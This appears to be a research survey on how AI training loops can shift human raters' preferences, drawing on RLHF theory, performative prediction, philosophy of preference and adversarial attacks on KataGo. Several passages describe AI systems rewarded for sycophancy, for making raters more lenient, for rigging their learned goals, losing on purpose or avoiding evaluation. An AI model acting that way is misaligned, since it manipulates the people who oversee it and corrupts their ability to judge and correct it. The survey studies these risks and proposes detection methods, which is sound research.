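Gauthier and colleagues derive a similar split for the reward model. A language model's answers become the next round's comparisons, so they change how the reward model will score later answers. Standard training omits the term for this effect because it holds the reward model fixed while it updates the language model. They argue that the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those answers can reinforce the errors. They propose restoring the missing term as a penalty,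 which prevented the problem in small simulations and in a test with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

Their analysis assumes that a single reward model best fits the data and that people's true preferences are fixed. The second assumption makes foresight helpful. When people reliably mark down a bad answer, training a model to account for future ratings discourages that answer. But if answers can change people's preferences, the same training can also reward the model for making raters more lenient. A developer would want training to account for changes in the reward model without rewarding changes in the raters, but both kinds of change affect training through the same comparisons.

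Ordinary RLHF therefore rewards a model for influencing a rater before she gives her verdict, but not for shifting raters' standards over several months. Because she judges an answer after reading it, flattery or an authoritative tone earns reward if it wins her over by then. Carroll and colleagues interpret sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as this kind of influence. Some of the influence may last beyond the verdict, in which case training would have rewarded the cause of a lasting change, though only for its immediate effect.

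### Objectives that favour earlier or later selves

Carroll and colleagues work out when an objective gives an agent an incentive to influence a person. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that takes actions, moves between states and collects rewards, and let the rewards depend on the person's changing cognitive state $\theta$. The agent influences the person if $\theta$ develops differently from how it would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under that objective influences the person.

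In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob objects to the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them should convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that aims to please Bob as he is at the end should convert him even if it plans only one step ahead, because his original objection no longer counts.

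| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | When influence can pay | Similar existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | When the changed person gives more reward for long enough | Recommender systems trained on engagement |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Even within one step | RLHF |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | When it keeps him as he was, or when his original goal requires changing him | Fitting a reward model once, then training on long conversations |
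| Natural shifts reward | The person he would have become without the system | When those selves would favour it | Some research on recommender systems |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with his natural development left unchanged | Never, but the system may be able to do very little | None; a proposal |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | When it pays off immediately | RLHF and short-sighted recommender systems |
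| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | When serving that self's goals changes the person | Corrections for cognitive biases |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every self the person could become | When no self would rather the system had done nothing | None; a proposal |

Judging by a person's initial standard does not always prevent influence, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, Derek most wants to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves this original ambition encourages him to become one, and the poet he becomes scores every further step at −10. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer fits the reward model, a system with the same objective keeps him one and would convert him again if he recovered.

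Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about real-time reward. They assume that a person has two possible cognitive states, that the switch between them is one-way, and that nothing happens by chance. If the average reward per step is higher after the switch than the system could ever achieve without it, making the switch is optimal over a long enough horizon. For example, if switching loses 200 in reward but brings 5 more per step afterwards, the gains make up for the loss after 40 steps.

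Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now and damages their trust later, so only a system that looks far enough ahead will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a system with a longer horizon can also find kinds of influence that take many steps.

RLHF appears twice in the table because it resembles both objectives. Raters compare finished answers, so their ratings reflect their preferences after reading, and training often treats each answer as a separate problem, which keeps the horizon short. Training on long conversations that are rated only at the end would give a model more time to change the raters before they judge it.

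These results assume that somebody knows all the person's possible cognitive states and how the system's actions change them. No developer knows this about her raters. The definition of influence also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the system, which is hard to get if Chatbot Arena's newcomers arrived with standards formed on other chatbots. The examples prove that each objective can go wrong, but don't show how often. Choosing among the objectives also means deciding which of a person's selves should count, which can't be settled mathematically.

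Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend this approach by treating how a person's preferences change over time as something for designers to control. They want the changes to be coherent, grounded in evidence, endorsed on reflection and bounded to guard against manipulation. In the loop above, a simple bound would cap $ab$, the distance the rater moves in a round. The proposal is conceptual, and anyone applying it would first have to measure $s$. They also note that choosing an option can make people value it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak, so raters may shift their own standards a little whenever they judge a close pair.

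### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Carroll and colleagues ask what an objective rewards. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an earlier step, when an agent is still learning its objective and can influence what it learns. Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the reply as final. Banking is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who should be a doctor. A child who knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

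They call a learning process unriggable if the reward function $R$ that the agent can expect to learn is the same whatever policy $\pi$ it follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi'] \quad \text{for all policies } \pi, \pi'$$

A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them. For example, if both parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals the answer without changing it.

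An unriggable process can still lead an agent to do the opposite of what was intended. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for the two colours so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a one-half chance of being selected, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and loses on purpose.

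Riggable processes are worse, because an agent may accept a guaranteed loss to get the goal it prefers. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because a banker gets 9 points and a doctor only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to such a loss if its reward functions are suitably relabeled.

In another experiment, simple agents were trained on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and the two parents in different places. When both parents were going to recommend medicine, the agent avoided them. Without an answer, it counted each career as half right and went for the money, which it valued at 4.9 points. Judged by the goal the parents would have given it, this earned −0.1 points, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. Similarly, an AI system that expected raters to reject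 its answers would benefit from never being rated.

Feedback in the loop above is riggable by this definition. Raters end up with the standard $g + ab/k$, which depends on the model through $b$, so the feedback is riggable unless the rater ignores the model or the model never overshoots. In a game with a large $k$ the effect may be tiny, but the definition covers effects of any size. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, and repeated rounds of RLHF fit that description.

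A riggable process causes this kind of harm only if something exploits it. The agents on the grid learned about their goal while pursuing it, and training rewarded them for whole episodes that included the question. RLHF usually holds the reward model fixed while it trains the language model, so the language model isn't rewarded for influencing the goals it will be given later. It would have an incentive to influence them if a developer rewarded it for its ratings over many rounds, or if it planned for its own later training.

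Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer tells the agent to pursue the goal that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed default policy, or had never been switched on. Applied to raters, this means training the model on the standard they would have had without it. The method prevents rigging, but it can also rule out informed changes in raters' standards. Without AlphaGo, professionals would presumably still reject the early 3-3 invasion, and a system held to their opinion would avoid the move.

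### Where retraining settles

Most developers release a model, collect new data and retrain, without trying to predict how people will respond to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the results of this approach when a prediction changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

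Write $\phi$ for a model and $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ for the data that people produce when that model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution, where $\ell$ is the error on one item $Z$:

$$\phi_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\phi), \qquad \phi_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}\,\ell(Z;\phi)$$

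A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If a forecaster says that heads has a chance of $0.5 + \phi$, the true chance is $0.7 + 0.2\phi$. A neutral forecast of 50% therefore makes the true chance 70%. If she then forecasts 70%, it rises to 74%, and if she forecasts 74%, it rises to 74.8%. Retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast equals the true chance. The optimal forecast is 83%, though the true chance is then only 77%. Exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers her expected squared error from 0.188 at the 75% forecast to 0.183.

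If raters take the place of the coin, a stable reward model correctly predicts people who have been reading answers trained on its own scores. An optimal reward model would predict them even better by helping to make them predictable. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error and doesn't mean that the raters are better off. Plain retraining, which only looks for stability, corresponds to drift that nobody optimises for, while a search for the optimum favours reward models that influence raters. Stability doesn't mean that the raters' standards are good either. At $k = 0.5$, the rater in the loop is stable with her standard 0.04 from where it should be.

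Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data change when the model changes, $\gamma$ measures how clearly one model fits the data best, and $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. In the coin example, each round of retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining distance. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If everyone does the opposite of what the model predicts, the model can alternate between two predictions forever. Raters who tired of any style as soon as it became common could similarly keep a developer switching between styles.

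Stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly to the model and the error function is well behaved. Without such conditions, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives one example in which a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimum and another in which retraining converges to the worst model available.

RLHF doesn't generally meet the conditions for convergence. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that a small change in the reward model can produce a very different language model, and so very different answers for raters to judge. Sudden jumps are also common when people act on a cut-off, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). A developer who keeps only answers above a certain score creates such a cut-off.

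Later research relaxes the requirement that people respond smoothly. The method in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable mixtures, in which an institution chooses at random among several models, with exponentially fewer releases than an earlier method that also did not require smoothness. This would be useful for a developer who can collect only a few rounds of human ratings.

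The assumption that people have no memory is harder to drop. In the original framework, releasing the same model twice must produce the same data both times. But a rater who has read polished answers for a year probably won't return to her old standard as soon as the developer brings back an old model. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extension in which people's response depends on the history of released models, which fits raters better.

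In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward function can depend on the policy in use, and the goal is to find the optimal policy, meaning the one that earns the most reward after the reward function has changed in response. This goal makes sense if the reward measures something like delivery times, but if the reward comes from raters, the optimal policy may be the one that makes them easy to please.

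### Many raters and one model

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there can be more than one stable model. Where raters and a model end up may therefore depend on where they started. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a whole population to settle on a false belief even though everyone keeps receiving good evidence.

In their model, $N - 1$ people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a noisy measurement at every step and consults the AI, which has learned from everyone's current beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, though it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. If the AI gives people's beliefs a weight $\lambda_1$ and people give the AI's belief a weight $\lambda_2$, recycled confidence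 grows on each trip around the loop by a factor of

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

When the factor is above 1, recycled confidence compounds while new measurements add only a fixed amount per step. Chance errors in the early measurements then outweigh everything that comes later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain not to converge on the truth. The group converges on the truth when the factor is 1 or less. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the factor is exactly 1. Raising both weights to 0.11 increases it to 1.21, so recycled confidence grows almost sevenfold in ten trips.

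The rater in the earlier loop responded to outcomes with the same strength $k$ however long she had been rating. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people become so confident that new evidence hardly moves them, as if $k$ shrank towards zero. An early accident is enough to fix their beliefs, even if the AI doesn't overshoot in any particular direction.

Developers double count in the same way if they treat labels from raters who have read their model's output as independent evidence about it. Other parts of the mathematical model are less realistic. A reward model fits an average of people's verdicts and doesn't become more certain without limit. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, which would keep the factor down. They also acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities learned independently of people work against lock-in.

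Go falls outside this model because engines such as AlphaGo Zero don't learn from professionals' opinions. $\lambda_1$ is therefore zero, and so is the factor, however much professionals trust the engine. Professionals can still adopt an engine's errors, but they can't feed those errors back and make the engine more confident. Chatbots trained on human ratings can be part of such a loop, so the absence of runaway error in Go would be little reassurance about them.

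Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of the language model GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on a topic and repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The same language model simulated both the people and the authority, so some of this convergence may reflect the model's own tendencies.

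Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. In a year of conversations on a site offering access to ChatGPT, the moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred. People might have used the new versions for different tasks.

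Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, come closest to the rater's loop, because their model learns from people's choices while people's preferences $v_t$ move towards its average output $\bar{m}_{t+1}$:

$$v_{t+1} = (1-a)\,v_t + a\,\bar{m}_{t+1}$$

In these models, if the AI model trains only on outputs that people picked, a kind of output with a large enough initial advantage eventually becomes the only kind the AI model produces, and people's preferences shift to match. If a large enough share of the training data comes from a fixed outside source, the final state of the AI model and the preferences doesn't depend on where they started.

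In a test with an image generator, Wei and colleagues simulated people who initially liked only aeroplanes. Aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When 90% of the training data came from a balanced set of photographs, each of the ten kinds of image stayed near 10%.

The takeover in this test is weak evidence about the effects of changing preferences, though, because repeatedly training on the images that people picked would have produced much the same takeover even if their preferences had never changed. The simulated people's preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, and changing that rate mostly affected how fast they drifted.

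With the settings Wei and colleagues used, the guarantee of a single end point applies only if people's picks make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data, but the test worked with 10%. They say the condition assumes the worst case and that larger shares can work in practice. Developers therefore can't use this condition to decide how much outside data they need.

Outside data also restrain the model but not the raters. In the rater's loop, they reduce $b$ and leave $k$ unchanged, so they can slow a rater's drift but give her no way to find out that she is wrong. They also hold the model to whatever standard they contain. For example, professional games from before 2016 would have given a Go program a stable reference, but they would have kept pulling it away from the early 3-3 invasion.

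## Which standard to train on, and how to detect a shift

The Go professional called the early 3-3 invasion bad in 2015 and good in 2018, and the developer can train the model towards only one of these verdicts. She knew more when she gave the later one, but no engine had influenced the earlier one. Before choosing, the developer could also find out why she changed her mind. Philosophers have long debated versions of this choice, and the developer would need different data for each answer.

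### Trusting the better-informed rater

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that the way to find out which of two pleasures is better is to ask people who have experienced both. Later philosophers developed informed-preference theories, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing whether a desire survives when the person confronts those facts repeatedly and vividly. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), asked what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want.

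By Mill's test, the professional was a better judge in 2018 than in 2015, because by then she knew AlphaGo's shorter sequence as well as the textbook one. A developer who trained on her 2015 verdict would be holding her to an opinion she had only because she didn't yet know the shorter sequence.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and compared the agents' final answers with solutions from the experts who had supplied the problems. They first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they learned that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors. In each of these cases the corrected solution agreed with Astra's, leaving Astra with 49 of the 50 right. A model trained on the experts' first solutions would have learned their mistakes.

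The experts could find the errors in their own calculations, so they didn't have to trust Astra. That makes this a good example of an informed change, though the experts changed what they believed about particular answers, not what they wanted from an answer. But Chandra and colleagues describe re-examining only solutions that disagreed with Astra's. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

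Checking only the disagreements can make a model look better than it is, even if every correction is right. Suppose on 100 problems the model and the expert are both right on 88, the expert alone is wrong on 6, the model alone is wrong on 2, and both make the same mistake on 4. The model's true score is 94, but it gets 92 against the expert's original solutions and 98 after the expert corrects the 6. A developer can avoid this by also rechecking a random sample of the answers on which the expert and the model agree.

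A deeper difficulty with Mill's test is that experience can damage a judge as well as inform her. Mill knew that some people who have known both kinds of pleasure choose the kind he considered lower, and he explained that they had lost the capacity for the higher. That may be true, but it means that having tried both isn't enough, and someone has to decide which experienced judges are still competent. An essay rater who has read a model's prose for a year has met both the odd personal voice and the polished one, but she may no longer be able to recognize what she used to like in the odd one.

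Physicists' taste in problems could change in the same way. According to Chandra and colleagues, physicists roughly agree on which problems are interesting, while agents asked to propose new ones focus too much on details that a person might find dull. Nobody has reported that working with agents changes physicists' taste. But if physicists came to enjoy those details after ten years of working with agents, they could not use a calculation to check whether their taste had improved.

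Defenders of the later standard can reply that they meant the opinion of someone who has found out more, not simply the latest opinion, so the developer should ask for it after the rater has seen how the answer worked. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried this with a browser extension called BITE. After a user talked with a chatbot about one of nine everyday topics, such as travel or shopping, the extension asked the user to rate the conversation. It asked again when the user opened an email that resembled the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about a trip.

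Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. When they changed a rating, they usually lowered it. Trust fell in 32 conversations and rose in 8, while clarity fell in 29 and never rose. Of the five qualities tested, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045). The p-value for clarity was 0.068, but 29 changes in the same direction would have given a much lower value unless the test compared each person's average ratings. The evidence therefore probably amounts to eight data points at most.

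The extension also could not detect what had happened. An email can share words with a conversation before anyone has acted on the advice, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. The interviews better show what waiting can add. One participant had repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another said the repeated surveys had made her warier of how readily the chatbot approved of things, so the questionnaire seems to have changed her mind without any new result.

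A delayed rating has another weakness as a measure of learning, because the rater has usually read more of the model's output in the meantime. A developer could separate the two influences by waiting equally long in every case and revealing the outcome for only a random half of the answers. With $v_i$ again standing for the rater's approval of answer $i$, the effect of the outcome is

$$P(v_i \mid \text{after the delay, outcome shown}) - P(v_i \mid \text{after the delay, outcome hidden})$$

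If the rater's later verdicts differ from her original ones even with the outcome hidden, something other than the outcome caused the change, such as exposure, mood or a closer reading. The comparison works for code, recipes and hotel bookings, which succeed or fail within days, but not for the essay, because the developer has no outcome to show.

### Keeping a standard apart from the model

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preference" for a want that adjusts to what is available. He asked why anyone should judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants when the arrangement may have shaped those wants. The same question applies to a rater who reads one model's answers all day. She may like their evenness because she seldom sees anything else, in which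 case her approval is weak evidence that the model is good.

How poor depends on how well her approval separates good answers from bad ones, which the following ratio measures:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{approves} \mid \text{good answer})}{P(\text{approves} \mid \text{bad answer})}$$

Suppose half of all answers are good, and before exposure to the model a rater approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An answer she approves then has a 73% chance of being good. If after a year of exposure she approves 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% for an answer picked at random. But if she has learned to notice errors during that year, and now approves 90% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones, the chance rises to 86%. Agreement produced by a model can therefore be evidence in the model's favor. To tell which change has occurred,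 a developer needs some answers whose quality is known from another source.

Elster also suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. A preference that changed only because the options changed should change back when the old options return, while one based on experience should stay. A developer could have the rater read human writing, or another model's, for a few months and then repeat the old comparisons. The result would not be conclusive, since people forget things they have learned and keep habits they picked up for no good reason, but if half the change disappeared, that would still be some evidence of adaptation.

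A standard formed without the model's influence lacks whatever the model could have taught. An opinion's origin doesn't settle whether it is right, and the Go professionals of 2015 had been influenced too, by teachers and books that were wrong about the 3-3 invasion. Elster had no full account of an autonomous want, and treated it as what remains after removing wants with a suspect origin.

A developer could train on current raters and still keep a separate group, with little exposure to the model, only for evaluation. If the current raters think the model is improving and the separate group thinks it is getting worse, either the current raters have learned something or exposure to the model has biased them in its favor. The developer wouldn't yet know which, but would know to investigate.

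Raters with no exposure to AI are hard to find, even among specialists. Chandra and colleagues asked for problems whose answers nobody could look up, but they concede that the problems are not "untouched by AI", because some experts had used AI on their own solutions. The newcomers to Chatbot Arena also seem to have arrived with standards formed elsewhere. Looking for people who haven't used the particular model is more practical. A developer could, for instance, bring in new raters every few months and have them judge some of the same answers as the long-serving raters. If both groups have used similar chatbots at home, though, the comparison will understate how much chatbots have changed their standards.

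Independence also helps little if the rater can't tell whether an answer is right. A typical problem in the physics collection would take a world expert about a day or less and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Even the experts who set them made errors that were found only because a model's answer differed from theirs. For problems this hard, a developer could have an expert first solve the problem alone, or write down what a good answer has to contain. Only then would anyone compare the model's answer with what the expert wrote, using whatever tools they like.

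Recording the verdict first also helps in easier work, because it keeps the rater from anchoring on a model's score, suggested label or justification.

For absolute verdicts, Chen and colleagues recommend recording the date of each one and adjusting it by ratings of frozen references from the same period. This removed most of the drift when they tried it on Arena. The adjustment makes old and new ratings comparable, but it removes both informed and imitative changes in raters' standards. Chen and colleagues also point out that the problem occurs outside AI. On one online labour market, average feedback scores rose sharply over the years without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

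### How exam boards detect drifting markers

Exam boards have dealt for decades with markers whose standards shift, because a candidate's mark shouldn't depend on whether the marker reads the essay in the first week or the fourth. In one common method, called seeding, senior examiners agree on marks for a few scripts, and the board slips these unlabelled into each marker's queue. A marker who strays too far from the agreed marks has to stop, and someone else may re-mark the work. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running US survey of what pupils know, also mixes in answers from earlier years, so that a change in the scores given to those answers reveals a change in the marking.

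To compare markers who have read different scripts, testing researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. It uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. For a simple pass or fail, with a separate severity for each period, it becomes

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})} = B_n - C_{jt}$$

where $B_n$ is the quality of answer $n$ and $C_{jt}$ is the severity of rater $j$ in period $t$. An answer of quality 1 has a 73% chance of passing when the rater's severity is 0, and a 62% chance when it has risen to 0.5. Edward Wolfe, Bradley Moulder and Carol Myford (2001) used models of this family to look for changes in individual raters over time.

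Severity affects all answers in the same direction, so a rise in $C_{jt}$ corresponds to a higher threshold. A developer who suspects that raters have also begun to weigh qualities differently can add a term $d_t f_n$, where $f_n$ is 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one. If $d_t$ grows, raters are giving polish more weight relative to other qualities. This works only for features that someone has recorded.

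To have an 80% chance of noticing that a pass rate has fallen from 70% to 65%, a developer needs roughly 1,400 independent ratings of frozen answers in each period, a small addition for a company that collects hundreds of thousands. Keeping the frozen answers from standing out is harder. Chatbot prose dates quickly, and a rater who recognises an answer as the work of an old model may mark it down for that, so some of the frozen answers should come from people.

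An exam board can treat every departure from the agreed marks as an error because its senior examiners have the authority to set the standard, but nobody has that authority over what counts as a good answer in general. If a Go school in 2017 had seeded its teachers' work with an early 3-3 invasion that a panel had marked as a mistake two years before, the check would have flagged the teachers who had rightly changed their minds about the move. Seeding can show how far raters' standards have moved, but the developer still has to find out whether they moved for a good reason.

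### Judging how the change happened

Keswani and colleagues ask whether a developer should respond to a change in someone's moral preferences by aligning the AI with the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or perhaps an average. They think the answer depends on why the preference changed. A change should count if the person has adopted new values after reflection, but not if she was tired or distracted. Their kidney-allocation study shows that choices alone don't reveal which of these happened. They also count judgment that evolves with more exposure to the moral question as legitimate. This seems reasonable, but raters usually see the question together with the model's answers.

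Kanwal and Tran turn the idea into five tests for a system that influences people's preferences. One of them, epistemic integrity, requires that the factual beliefs behind a preference not become less accurate on average. The Go professional seems to pass, judging by results, because she is now less wrong about how the invasion would turn out. Bob fails, because in Carroll and colleagues' example an AI system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. The test covers only factual errors, so it doesn't rule out the change in the essay rater who now prefers polish for its own sake.

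Another test, reflective endorsement, is whether the person, looking back at the end, would have wanted things to go differently. Bob would pass easily, since he is now glad that somebody made him see things differently. Kanwal and Tran allow for a version that requires endorsement over a whole period rather than only at the end, which would give his earlier objections some weight.

Bounded influence limits how far the system may move a person from where she would otherwise have been. If $\theta_t$ is her state at time $t$, $\pi$ the system's policy and $\pi_0$ some baseline policy, the requirement is

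$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

where $d$ measures distance. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline at any moment. Take the rater from the earlier loop who moves 0.02 a round with no outside correction, and assume she would otherwise have stayed put. With $\delta_{\max} = 0.05$ she crosses the limit in the third round, although she never moves quickly. The limit would also stop a professional who had correctly changed her mind about the invasion by more than that. A sensible baseline would help a little. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor, who is also supposed to change people.

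The other two tests concern a person's aims as a whole. Inner coherence is met when her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values support each other. Lee Sedol's case fails this test, because following engines would have served his goal of winning but undermined his idea of Go as an art. Empowerment under uncertainty is met when the system preserves a person's options while it is unclear what she wants. A developer could apply this to raters by continuing to show them varied answers, including some that the current reward model scores low. Otherwise raters may never get the chance to discover that they like such answers.

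The main objection is that somebody has to choose the tests and set the limits. Kanwal and Tran say that their five tests are normative choices and not uniquely correct. They add that a comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction or discrimination, because intervention may then be necessary. The developer is badly placed to make these decisions because it benefits from raters who are easy to please. The raters are badly placed too, because they have already changed by the time the question comes up. A panel of outside experts would be more neutral, but its members have probably been using the same chatbots.

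Part of the answer is to agree on criteria before raters are exposed to the model. Raters, developers and some future users could decide what would count as an improvement, such as fewer factual errors in an audit or fewer complaints from readers. In 2015, no Go professional could have predicted the return of the 3-3 invasion, but nearly all of them would have agreed that winning more games counted in a move's favour. Agreement would be much harder to reach on tone or style. The developer would then have to admit that it is choosing between two tastes, and it might do better to let users choose for themselves.

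### A trap that KataGo could not see

Criteria set in advance are only as reliable as the tool used to measure them. In Go, that tool is usually KataGo, which players study with and researchers use to grade human moves. In 2022, researchers found a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The first version exploited a technicality in the scoring rules, so they blocked that and trained another. Training the new version took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human strength. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. But it otherwise played terrible Go and lost to amateurs.

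The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains the trap. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds that ring. KataGo doesn't detect that the ring is in danger, although it has many chances to save it. The attacker captures the whole ring and wins.

A person can do the same. The American amateur Kellin Pelrine learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without further help from a computer, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Pelrine is one of Wang's co-authors and a strong player, one level below the top amateur ranking according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. But the idea isn't difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can easily tell novices how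 to defend against it.

David Wu, who created KataGo, explained in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, why the program misjudges groups of stones that loop back on themselves. A group is safe if it has two eyes, enclosed points that the opponent can't take away. Players use a rule of thumb to tell real eyes from false ones by looking at the points diagonally next to them. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for looped ones. Looped groups are very rare in the games KataGo learned from, so it applies what it knows about ordinary groups and gets the answer wrong. People make the same mistake at first but usually understand once someone explains it.

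KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. The repaired versions defended well against the original attack, and the researchers trained a new attack against each one.

| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
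| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own version, after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows don't form a clean trend because the attackers differ, and some had more training than others. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, concludes that the December 2023 version was harder to attack but still not fully defended. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. They showed that a Go program with a different kind of neural network is vulnerable to the ring too. In the interview, David Wu said that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. He considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many variations to cover with examples.

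A second AI model trained in much the same way as the first may not be an independent check on raters' verdicts, because it may share the first model's errors. The original attack on KataGo also worked against other superhuman engines without being retrained, so a player who had checked the ring with a second engine could have got the same wrong answer. This isn't a reason to distrust KataGo's evaluation of ordinary openings. Rings hardly ever occur in games between people, so professionals are unlikely to have absorbed the error.

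The attack also complicates the choice between early and late standards. An amateur who has never used an engine can judge the ring correctly when a professional who defers to KataGo gets it wrong, though the professional is the better judge of almost everything else. A developer can therefore look for the questions on which each group is reliable, instead of adopting one group's standard for everything.

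Wang and colleagues found the weakness by searching for it, after KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting it. A developer could search for similar weaknesses in raters by training a model to write answers that long-serving raters approve and an independent check rejects. Most of these answers would probably never appear in ordinary rating. The weaknesses may be harder to fix in the reward model than in the raters. David Wu thinks that people often grasp the idea needed to fix such a weakness from a few examples, whereas a neural network needs a great many. A reward model that has learned from corrected verdicts to penalise one kind of padding may still reward another.

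### Matching the check to the shift

No single check covers everything that could have happened to a rater. The checks that take little effort show that something has changed, so a developer could run them all the time and save the more laborious ones for changes that matter.

| Kind of shift | Sign in the data | Check that would reveal it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | Reversals in both directions, mostly on close pairs | The same pair twice in one session, in a different order | Low |
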